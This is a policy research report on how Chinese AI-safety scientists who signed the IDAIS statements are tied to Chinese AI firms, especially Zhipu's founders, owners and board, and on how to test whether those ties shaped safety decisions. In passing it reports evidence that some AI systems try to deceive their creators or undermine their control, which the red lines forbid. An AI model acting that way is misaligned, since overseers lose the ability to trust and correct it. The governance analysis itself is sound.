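# Ties between Chinese AI safety scientists and Chinese AI companies, and whether they shape company decisions

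## The scientists, the statements they signed and the companies

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have signed international statements warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophes, including human extinction. Many of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where much of the country's AI industry originated. Zhipu, a leading developer of language models, grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, and the founders of its competitor Moonshot studied at the university. So the scientists who warn about AI often know its developers as teachers, students or colleagues, and a few of them also develop it themselves.

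A *signatory* here is anyone who has signed at least one international statement on extreme AI risk. A *tie* is a documented relation between a signatory and a company: founding it, owning part of it, sitting on its board, working for it, advising it, or teaching and doing research with its people. Whether a tie exists can mostly be looked up, but it is much harder to tell whether it changes what the company does about safety. Any fair test of that has to start from what the signatories asked companies to do.

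Most of the relevant statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), five meetings between 2023 and 2026 at which Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on a common text and signed it. The Safe AI Forum runs the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no funding from corporate AI labs.

### The signatories

Andrew Yao, the most eminent of the Chinese signatories, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists him as dean of both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of Artificial Intelligence at Tsinghua. The institute houses the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate programme whose graduates found and work at some of China's leading AI start-ups. Yao is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute,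 which co-hosted one of the IDAIS meetings.

Yao's warnings are just as strong when he speaks to a domestic audience. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes his speech to the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He also has official standing. President Xi Jinping sent him a public letter that year praising his scientific work. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026) reports that at the 2026 conference he sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion", and presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety testing.

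Xue Lan, a policy scholar rather than a computer scientist, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert body under the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. In April 2026 he spoke in Washington at a public meeting on existential risk convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). In an interview with Tsinghua I-AIIG, he rejected the idea of a race between the US and China and instead described a race among companies to offer the best models "while minimizing the risks to society".

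Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), where he holds a chair. He started IDAIS with Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. He also served as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, the review of evidence that Bengio leads.

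Four other names recur. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has briefed the UN Security Council on the danger of human extinction from AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Zhang HongJiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. His successor is Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University.

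### The companies

A frontier company trains general-purpose models near the limit of current capability. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven such companies in China. It stresses that they release their systems with *open weights*, which means anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines.

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has the closest institutional link to Tsinghua. Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin and fellow Tsinghua graduates founded in 2023, makes Kimi. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Soon after it released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping.

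The older technology groups have far more money and many more businesses outside AI. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, develops Hunyuan. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. The smaller developers include StepFun and MiniMax, both in Shanghai, and 01.AI, investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up. RealAI, which also appears in the signatory lists, sells tools for making AI systems secure and does not compete to build the most advanced models.

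### What each meeting asked, and who signed

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates it to 18–20 October 2023, while the organisers give 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit began at Bletchley Park. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists only four signatories based in China, none of whom signed as a company executive: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang.

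*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes the English text of the statement. In much of it, the signatories called on governments to prevent the worst outcomes from "malicious or careless actors", rein in reckless competition and set up a process for international coordination. They also wanted states to make developers register their advanced systems and submit to audits, and called for procedures to shut down a dangerous system immediately. They also asked developers directly to spend roughly a third of their research budgets on safety.

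The Beijing meeting on 10–11 March 2024 drew a larger and more mixed Chinese group, with thirteen signatories based in China. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang signed again, and Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Huang Tiejun joined them, along with BAAI's director Wang Zhongyuan and the alignment researcher Yang Yaodong of Peking University. The other four came from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; and the investor Tian Suning, chairman of the software group AsiaInfo.

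The text they signed sets out *red lines*, meaning things no AI system should be able or allowed to do. Under the wording Silicon UK reproduced, no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The text also rules out systems that seek power, deceive their creators, conduct cyberattacks or help build weapons of mass destruction.

The last five words of that clause matter for judging companies because they allow a developer's engineers to use today's model to write training code for the next one, provided people approve the work and take part in it. A model that started its own retraining would cross the line. The clause does not say how much human help is enough, so it is unclear how it applies when staff approve everything but contribute less and less.

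The Beijing text is specific about machines but puts few explicit duties on the firms that build them. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, classes it as applying mainly to governments rather than the private sector. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that on the second day the scientists presented the red lines in person to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee. The same account reports that the officials expressed enthusiasm but does not record what the executives thought, and Lee did not sign the statement.

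The Venice meeting of 5–8 September 2024 focused on enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes three days of work on mechanisms to stop anyone from breaching the Beijing red lines. Most of the proposals were again for governments: agreements and institutions for emergencies, funding for research on how to verify safety claims, and possibly market access that depends on meeting global standards. But this time developers also bore a burden of proof. The text, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says that frontier developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) still classifies the document as one for governments, which is reasonable because the requirement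 depends on authorities being willing to examine what companies show them.

Twelve people based in China signed in Venice, counting Zhang Ya-Qin. The organisers' records conflict on him. The list for the meeting omits him, but the accompanying text places him there, and the IDAIS profile page marks him as a Venice signatory. Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang also signed. The only company signatory among the twelve was Tang Jie, who signed as chief scientist of Zhipu and professor at Tsinghua. He endorsed the red lines six months after Zhipu's chief executive did. Tang and Huang Tiejun also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate appeal from 2025, whose *Individual Signatories* identifies Tang as founder of Z.ai.

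The scientists' meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 focused on deception, and on evidence that some existing systems already try to undermine their creators' control. The demands on developers became more concrete. IDAIS summarises them as mandatory safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring both before and after release. The scientists also wanted systems to be safe by design rather than patched afterwards. They called on governments to agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards.

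Company executives did sign in Shanghai, including Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, and Tian Tian of RealAI, who signed for a second time. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Fu Ying also signed, as did two officials of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. Nobody from Zhipu or ByteDance signed this time. As in Beijing, the scientists then presented their statement to senior officials and to executives of Chinese technology companies.

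The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, produced the most detailed instructions for developers so far. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the whole statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predict that within a year people with few resources will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have, and that biological misuse will follow. They say developers should give trusted defenders early access to powerful models so that they can fix vulnerabilities first. Developers should also verify the identity of users of the most dangerous cyber capabilities, watch for misuse, and train models to refuse dangerous biological requests. Together with governments, they should set capability thresholds that trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delay. The signatories want this in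 a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also call on governments to harden critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to evaluate models, and require companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed in London. It is less clear whether a Chinese company executive did. Neither of Tsinghua's two news items about the meeting names one, but that is weak evidence, because the university had every reason to feature its own professors.

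Across the first four meetings, four people from Chinese frontier companies signed statements: two from Zhipu, one from ByteDance and one from StepFun. Nobody from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed. The signatures are personal, so even a chief executive's endorsement of a red line does not commit his company to it.

### From statements to norms

Many of the proposals in the five texts, such as a treaty or an international body, are beyond the power of any single company. The rest are a fairly short list of *safety norms*, rules of conduct that an outsider could see a company follow or break. Outsiders usually check for this in a *system card*, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

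| Norm for the developer | Where it comes from | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Shanghai, London | Published results of tests that predate the release |
| Delay or restrict the release of a model that passes a danger threshold | London | A stated threshold; a postponed or staged release |
| Keep systems from crossing the red lines | Beijing, Venice | Test results on self-copying, deception, weapons and cyberattacks |
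| Let outsiders check the safety claims | Oxford, Venice | An independent audit, or evidence given to a regulator |
| Monitor use and control access to the riskiest abilities | Shanghai, London | Identity checks, trusted-user schemes, reports of misuse |
| Filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models | London | A description of the filter and of its effect |
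| Spend about a third of the research budget on safety | Oxford | A spending figure |

Some of the norms are more useful than others for distinguishing between companies. The spending target is precise, but outsiders can hardly use it because companies seldom report safety research as a separate cost. Anyone can see a staged release, but a company can have commercial reasons for one.

Open weights complicate the list further, because identity checks and monitoring work only when users reach a model through the developer's own servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't see how they use the model or take it back. The London text therefore says a delay is especially important for open releases. Its other remedy for open models is filtering the training data, though it says this is no "durable standalone solution" and may only slow things down. The signatories also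 disagree about how worrying open release is. In a 2025 newspaper article, Fu Ying disputed Bengio's view, conceding that open models may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency helps people find problems. A Chinese company that publishes its weights can therefore cite one prominent signatory against another.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese companies are harder to check against these norms because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". Tsinghua AIR's Chinese news report on the London meeting uses it in the name of the dialogues on AI *safety* and, a few paragraphs later, for national *security*. Translators handle this in different ways. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, translates one official phrase as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

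In Chinese regulation, *anquan* often refers to matters far from extreme risk. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out *anquan* assessments, which Singer and colleagues note focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive output. So a company that announces a new *anquan* team, or says its model has passed an *anquan* assessment, may have done what the signatories ask for, or it may equally have hired people to keep a chatbot off forbidden topics or protect its servers from hackers. To tell which, one has to look at what the tests covered.

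### CnAISDA

The signatories do have an institution of their own. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. The founders, as Tsinghua I-AIIG lists them, are eight existing bodies:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
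- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry

No company is among them. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its Chinese name uses the word "network", which is a more accurate description. The Chinese name also puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order. Singer and colleagues suspect that each version is aimed at its audience.

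Its leadership overlaps heavily with the IDAIS lists. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article by the same three authors, names Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Xu Wei of Tsinghua, Wei Kai of CAICT and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory among its leaders, and describes Fu Ying as its main public spokesperson. All of them except Zhou have signed at least one IDAIS statement, and Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting.

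CnAISDA has no power over companies. Unlike the British and American institutes, which test frontier models themselves, it was set up chiefly to represent China abroad and to advise the government. In the autumn of 2025 it still had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. AI Frontiers calls it more of an "engagement platform than a supervision system". An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but its exact position within or alongside the state remains unclear.

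Some CnAISDA members, including CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, evaluate models. Some of these evaluations cover catastrophic risks, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of the work hard to judge. The members run the evaluations as separate institutions, and belonging to the network gives them no extra authority. CnAISDA has also lent its name to a round of voluntary company pledges, which DeepSeek did not join.

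By mid-2026 CnAISDA was organising workshops on evaluation and standards, with company representatives among the guests, and described its future work as research, standards and international dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight ministries, agencies and security organs with a stake in frontier AI, plus CnAISDA as an emerging technical network, and concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". Yao, Xue and their colleagues can use CnAISDA to invite a company to a workshop, but not to make the company test a model or hold one back.

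## What would show that a tie changed a decision

A company can send people to a CnAISDA workshop, listen to the scientists, and then ignore what they said. A person has *access* when a company's decision-makers listen to them, *authority* when they have the right to make or block a decision, and *influence* only when they have changed a decision.

To change a decision is to get the company to do something it would not otherwise have done. The idea comes from the political scientist Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, who imagined standing on a street corner and silently commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A policeman who sends the same traffic down a side street does. Dahl measured power as a difference between two probabilities:

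M = P(response if the person acts) − P(response if the person does not act)

In his example, a professor has access to a student who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor politely recommends the book and the chance stays at 1%, the professor has had no influence and M is zero. If the professor instead threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98.

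A scientist can also have access to a company's leaders without authority over its decisions. A professor who dines with the chief executive every month, for example, has no vote on whether to release a model. Even a director who has a vote may hear about the model only after its release.

Influence without access is less obvious. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, gives the example of European farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how the farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. The lobbies may then get their way without lobbying. Similarly, a company might drop a plan because it expects a well-known scientist to attack it. Even when a group has both access and influence, the access may not have caused the influence. *Does Access Lead to Influence?*, a study of European interest groups, raises the possibility that groups get more of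 both because others think they are powerful.

Board members often have authority without influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and attribute the gap to differences in information. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who has not studied the options will approve the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse. If a board studies one release in five, and management always knows which option it prefers, management makes the choice four times in five, although the board keeps its right to overrule. A single outside director is weaker still, with one vote among several. Dahl's example of the XYZ Corporation shows the opposite case, influence without authority. The president announces every new policy and gets immediate compliance,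 but the head of sales proposed each policy to the president first.

### Selection, common cause and display

Suppose a company has a signatory on its board and also tests its models carefully. These two facts don't show whether he brought about the testing, because the company might have done it without him.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) uses the example of Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, the two may be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or the bridge may be collapsing under them both. Stopping Joey from jumping would keep Ian on the bridge only in the first case.

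*Selection* is the case of the two friends who already liked jumping. A company that means to test its models appoints a professor who favours testing, and it would have run the tests without him. Shalizi and Thomas show why this is hard to rule out. If like-minded people and companies choose each other, the professor's views are evidence of the company's inclinations, and so predict its conduct even if he never speaks at a meeting. If nobody can observe those inclinations, data on ties and behaviour can't separate selection from influence without strong assumptions.

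One remedy is to find out what the company had promised, whom it had hired and which tests it ran before the professor joined. Another is to compare it with a company that asked the same professor to be a director and was turned down, because that company made the same choice without getting his advice.

Influence through appointments can also be hidden. Dür points out that interest groups sometimes get their way by helping to choose who decides. If a professor recommends a former student as head of safety, the student may introduce tests the professor wants without being asked.

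A professor and a company may act alike because of a *common cause*. For example, a regulator may tell all developers to test for biological risks in the same month that the professor, who has read the draft rules, recommends it. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the problem to watching a person and a mirror image move together. You can't tell from watching alone which one moves the other, or whether something else moves both, unless you know some optics. Here, you need to know the rules' dates, their wording and which companies they bind. Separating these explanations is harder in China because some signatories also advise the government. A professor who helped draft the rule did influence the company, but through the state rather than through his tie to the company.

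*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both problems as nearly ubiquitous in research on social networks. They also arise in studies of how practices spread between boards.

A simpler case is *display*, in which the company puts a famous name on its website without changing anything it does. A less obvious form is to start publishing tests the company had always run, which changes its documents but not its conduct.

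### Four tests of influence

To find what caused a single decision, political scientists often use *process tracing*, which means reconstructing the steps from the suspected cause to the outcome and checking each step against rival explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence by how much it can prove. Failing a *hoop test* rules an explanation out, as a murder suspect is ruled out if they were not in the area. A *smoking gun* strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence does not rule the explanation out. *Straws in the wind* are weak clues that carry weight only when several agree. Evidence that confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others is rare in social science, though a combination of weaker tests can come close.

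For ties between scientists and companies, four tests cover most of the ground.

**Timing.** Someone must have voiced the norm through the tie before the company decided. This is a hoop test, and it matches Dahl's requirements that the cause come first and that some connection exist between the two people. Passing it often means little. Bennett and Checkel (2012) note in *Process Tracing* that if a suspect never leaves the state, finding him there on the day of the murder proves nothing. Similarly, a professor who signs a statement every year and repeats it in lectures will have spoken before almost any safety decision, so the evidence should be a request about the specific decision. The exception is a company that acts early because it expects the request, in which case the claim depends on evidence of that expectation.

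**Content.** The decision should match a specific part of the norm that companies would be unlikely to adopt without the professor's influence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a professor influenced a company, and that 80% of influenced companies would run a given test. If 60% of uninfluenced companies would also run it, seeing the company run the test raises the chance of influence only to 25%. If 10% would, the chance rises to 67%. Because the IDAIS texts are public, matching a detail that the professor raised only in private is stronger evidence than matching the published wording.

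**The company gave up time, money or customers.** This is the best evidence that a change was not just for show, provided that the company would not have made the sacrifice anyway. The lack of a sacrifice is only weak evidence that the tie had no influence, because a professor can also get a company to make an easy change.

One kind of evidence that a tie changed a decision is that similar companies without the tie decided differently. Nobody can observe what the same company would have done without the tie, as Manski stresses, so other companies have to stand in for it. If they were subject to the same rules and did nothing, a common cause such as those rules is less likely to explain the decision. But the company with the tie may have been more cautious even before the tie formed. Any comparison is also rough because there are so few frontier companies. If the others copy the new practice,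 the difference disappears, and the comparison can miss the tie's influence.

### An invented case

Suppose a professor sits on the board of an AI company as an independent non-executive director, a board member who has no management job and must be independent of the company. In February, management plans to release an open-weight model on 1 April without biological testing. At the 3 March board meeting, the professor asks for a test of whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, with outside biologists grading the answers. Management objects to the delay but agrees a week later. The biologists find some dangerous answers, the engineers retrain the model, and the company releases it on 13 May, six weeks late. Two similar companies with no such director release models that spring without a biological test.

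For someone who can read the plan and the minutes, the case for influence is strong. The scientist's request came first, the company ran the test he described, management disliked the cost, and the other companies did not run the test. The February plan also counts heavily against selection, because it shows what management intended before he spoke. However, this evidence concerns only one release, and he may have no say over the next.

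Now change one fact at a time.

| Changed fact | What the evidence then supports |
|---|---|
| Management ordered the test on 20 February, before he asked | He backed a decision already made. Influence survives only if, say, an internal message shows that management expected his request |
| The company spends the six weeks testing for politically sensitive output instead | He may have made management more cautious in general, but it did not adopt his norm |
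| A shortage of servers would have delayed the release to 13 May anyway | He influenced the testing but not the date, and the delay is no longer evidence of cost |
| On 1 March a regulator told all developers to run such a test, and the other two companies also delayed | A common cause explains the test. He may still have affected its design |
| The company had promised biological tests for every model before it appointed him | Selection is the likelier explanation, though he may have held management to a promise that it was about to break |
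| The other two companies ran the same test, with no order from a regulator | The comparison no longer helps. If they started only after this company published its results, they may have copied it |
| The company thanks him in its system card but releases on 1 April without the test | He had access and a vote but no influence on this decision. The thanks are display |

The professor could also have influence without any visible change. Suppose management had planned to drop its existing cyberattack tests but kept them because he objected. An outsider would almost certainly misread this as a lack of influence. Dür describes the same difficulty with lobbyists who seem to achieve nothing because all they did was prevent a worse outcome.

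### What outsiders can and cannot see

Without the internal papers, an outsider has much less evidence about the invented case. Company filings show that the professor joined the board, the published list of signatories shows that he signed a statement, and the system card describes the biological test. But the outsider cannot see the February plan or the request of 3 March. If the company never announced a launch date, the outsider does not even know that the release was late. The content and comparison tests still work to some extent. The only evidence left for the timing test is that he had called for such tests at some point.

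Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but Dür warns that people misreport influence. Lobbyists overstate it to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and decision-makers like to deny that anyone swayed them. A professor may want credit for making a model safer, and the company may be glad to give it because his name reassures customers. Bennett and Checkel advise giving more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. A chief executive who complains in private that the professor delayed the company by six weeks therefore gives better evidence of influence than one who thanks him on stage. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend asking about events in the order they happened and asking directly about rival explanations. An interviewer would do well to ask who first proposed the test, and whether a regulator had been in touch, before mentioning the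 professor.

An outsider can also compare what the signatories wanted with what the company did, without tracing the private steps in between. This comparison detects influence behind closed doors, but it also counts every coincidental match as influence. Dür therefore expects it to overestimate influence and process tracing to underestimate it, and suggests combining the two. The comparison can also detect influence that involved no lobbying. But according to *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), studies typically cover issues on which interest groups actively lobby, and researchers know little about how far groups achieve their goals without lobbying.

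An outsider will often find no evidence that a tie changed a decision. How much that counts against influence depends on whether influence would have left evidence. Bennett and Checkel cite the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after 2003. Large weapons programmes leave documents and physical remains, so many months of fruitless searching convinced nearly everyone that there were none. A remark at a board meeting leaves at most a line in the minutes. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) suggests asking whether the people involved had any reason to leave traces. A company has good reason to publicise a delay that makes it look responsible, and just as good a reason to keep quiet about a quarrel between management and a director.

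Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the professor did and did not influence a release. If influence would leave a public trace only one time in ten, finding none lowers the estimate from 50% to 47%. If it would leave one nine times in ten, the estimate falls to 9%. Most private conversations are much closer to the first case. But without a public trace, the estimate also can't rise very far.

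Bennett and Checkel suggest that outsiders can use even internal documents they cannot read yet, by predicting what the documents will show. Checkel did this in a study of how officials in international organisations persuade one another, and meeting minutes released later matched his predictions. Anyone who believes that the invented professor caused the delay could write down now that the February plan had no biological test in it, and wait for the plan to become public through a lawsuit or a memoir.

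## Founders, owners and directors at Zhipu

Zhipu has been listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange since 8 January 2026, so it has to publish who owns it, who sits on its board and how it raises money. These disclosures show who has formal authority there. Zhipu also has the closest kind of tie, because two of its founders, Tang Jie and Zhang Peng, are signatories.

### From laboratory to company

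Zhipu came out of the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), a laboratory in Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology that studies how computers can extract, organise and use knowledge. Zhipu's founders set it up in June 2019. According to Zhipu, KEG led the development of GLM, the framework on which the company builds its models. Zhipu launched GLM in 2021 and began selling access to its models the same year.

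Li Juanzi leads KEG. She received her doctorate from Tsinghua in 2000 and has been a tenured professor there since 2008. She co-founded Zhipu and is a non-executive director, so she has no management job there.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive, earned all his degrees at Tsinghua and worked there from 2005 until December 2020, eighteen months after Zhipu began. He helped build AMiner, a search system for academic research, and later the GLM models. He finished his doctorate in June 2025, while running the company.

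Liu Debing, the chairman, has a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and spent five years as a research engineer at the Beijing laboratory of the media technology firm Technicolor before he became a senior engineer at Tsinghua. He and Li received prizes from the same two bodies in the same months of 2013 and 2017, which suggests that they were working together well before Zhipu existed.

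Tang Jie is the best known of the four and has the least formal role. Zhipu credits him as one of the scientists behind GLM, but he is not a director or a senior manager. He signed the Venice statement in 2024 as the company's chief scientist, but when Zhipu listed, it gave that title to Zhang Bo, an elderly and much-honoured AI researcher. Tang still speaks for the company. Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026) puts his view of Zhipu's strategy in its headline, and he explained his thinking at length in a letter that July.

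Tang signed in Venice as a Tsinghua professor, and *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* (Chang and Li, 2025) described him as director of a Tsinghua research centre in April 2025. He may well still have a post at the university, but nothing more recent confirms it.

### Who owns the company

The founders vote as a bloc. *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), an announcement that Zhipu issued under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, describes an April 2023 agreement that binds eight shareholders to act together. Five are individuals, namely Tang, Liu, Li Juanzi, Zhang Peng and Xu Bin, and the other three are partnerships.

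The bloc has shrunk each time the company sold new shares to investors. Chang and Li reported that the bloc controlled 36.96% of the votes in April 2025, when Tang directly held 7.41%.

| Date | Founders' group | Tang's own shares |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 36.96% | 7.41% |
| Just before the January 2026 listing | 33.03% | about 6.7% |
| Early July 2026 | 29.84% | 6.02% |
| After the share sale of 13 July 2026 | about 28.6% | about 5.8% |

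The two approximate figures for Tang are based on the assumption that he neither bought nor sold shares in 2026. *Knowledge Atlas Technology Ownership*, a page from the data vendor Simply Wall St, reported that he held 26.8 million shares that June, and both figures use that number. Zhang Peng directly owned less than 1% at the listing, though he may own more through the partnerships.

Simply Wall St also lists an employee share scheme that holds 15% of the company. The founders' group reaches its published total only if the scheme's shares are included, so about half of the founders' votes seem to come from shares set aside for staff.

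Tsinghua is a much smaller owner. Its technology-transfer company held 3.48% of Zhipu, which was built on the university's research, in June 2026. If it kept all its shares, the July sale reduced its stake to about 3.3%, slightly below the often-cited 3.5%. In June, the investment firm Legend Capital held 5.69%, the delivery company Meituan 3.86%, and Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, 3.61%. Tencent, which develops competing models, held 1.56% through an investment arm.

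### What the shares allow their holders to decide

Each Zhipu share carries one vote. Under Chinese company law, shareholders elect directors by a simple majority of the votes cast at a meeting. They need two-thirds of those votes to change the articles of association, issue new capital or merge with another company.

With 28.6% of the shares, the founders can't pass anything alone if every shareholder votes, but in practice many don't. The founders have a majority at any meeting where holders of less than about 57% of the shares vote, and they can block a change to the articles unless turnout reaches about 86%. If an investor proposed an article requiring biological tests before every release, the founders could probably defeat it, but they would need support from other large owners to add such an article themselves.

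The founders' share of the votes also fell below 30% in 2026. Hong Kong's listing rules treat anyone with 30% of the votes as a controlling shareholder. Zhipu described the founders' group that way before the listing, but now calls them the "single largest group of shareholders". If they bought enough shares to return to 30%, they would normally have to offer to buy everyone else's shares too, which they could hardly afford at Zhipu's current price.

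Tang can do little as a shareholder on his own. His stake of more than 1% lets him put a proposal on the agenda of a shareholders' meeting, but he would need 10% to demand that the company call one. He has also promised to vote with the group, so his influence depends largely on how its members settle disagreements. He commands 28.6% of the votes if the rule is that his view prevails, but is only one of eight members if the majority decides. Zhipu's summary of the agreement in the July announcement covers the duty to act together but not how disagreements are settled.

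Tsinghua's company can also propose a resolution. Chinese law lets a shareholder who has held 3% for 180 days ask to inspect the accounting books, so in principle the university could find out whether Zhipu meets the Oxford spending target. But Tsinghua can't block a decision or appoint a director by itself. Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin work for a university that owns a small part of Zhipu, but that doesn't give them authority over the company, and there is no sign that any of them has a say in how the university votes its shares.

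### The board in June 2026

Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Launch of GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 15 June, lists the company's nine directors. The company named the same nine in December 2025, shortly before its listing.

| Director | Seat | Background | Committees at the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Debing | Executive, chairman | Co-founder | Remuneration; ESG and strategy |
| Zhang Peng | Executive, chief executive | Co-founder, signatory | None |
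| Zhang Xiaohan | Executive, employee director | Manages data labelling and the Qingyan chatbot | None |
| Li Juanzi | Non-executive | Co-founder, Tsinghua professor | ESG and strategy (chair); audit; nomination |
| Li Jiaqing | Non-executive | President of Legend Capital | None |
| Wang Meng | Non-executive | Investment director at Ant Group | None |
| Yang Qiang | Independent | AI scientist, Hong Kong Polytechnic University | Nomination (chair); audit; ESG and strategy |
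| Xie Deren | Independent | Accounting professor, Tsinghua | Audit (chair); remuneration |
| Tang Ying | Independent | Former chairman of a digital marketing company | Remuneration (chair); nomination |

Of the signatories named so far, only Zhang Peng is on the board. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin are not, and neither is Tang Jie. Seven of the nine directors have studied or worked at Tsinghua, though Tang Ying only took a finance programme there. Li Juanzi and Xie were still professors there when the company listed. These ties make it easy for a Tsinghua scientist to get a hearing from the board, but the directors don't necessarily share Yao's fears. An accounting professor, for example, has no particular reason to.

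The three executive directors run the company or work for the people who do. One of them, Zhang Xiaohan, was 28 at the listing and had joined in 2021, before she finished her master's degree. Chinese law generally gives employees representation on the boards of companies with 300 or more staff, and Zhipu had 883 in mid-2025. But Zhang reports to managers who are also directors, so voting against them would take courage.

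Among the non-executives, Li Jiaqing and Wang Meng come from two of the largest outside investors. Meituan had slightly more shares than Ant in June, but none of its executives sat on the board. Li Juanzi is harder to classify because she is an academic with no management job, like an outside scientist, but she also co-founded the company and votes with the other founders.

Under Hong Kong's rules, independent directors are meant to act as a check on both founders and investors. Yang Qiang is the only AI scientist among them. He was the first head of Huawei's Noah's Ark research laboratory and co-founded 4Paradigm, a listed AI company. If management brought the board a report on whether a model could help someone make a weapon, he and Li Juanzi would be the non-executive directors best able to judge it, while the others would have to rely on someone else's summary.

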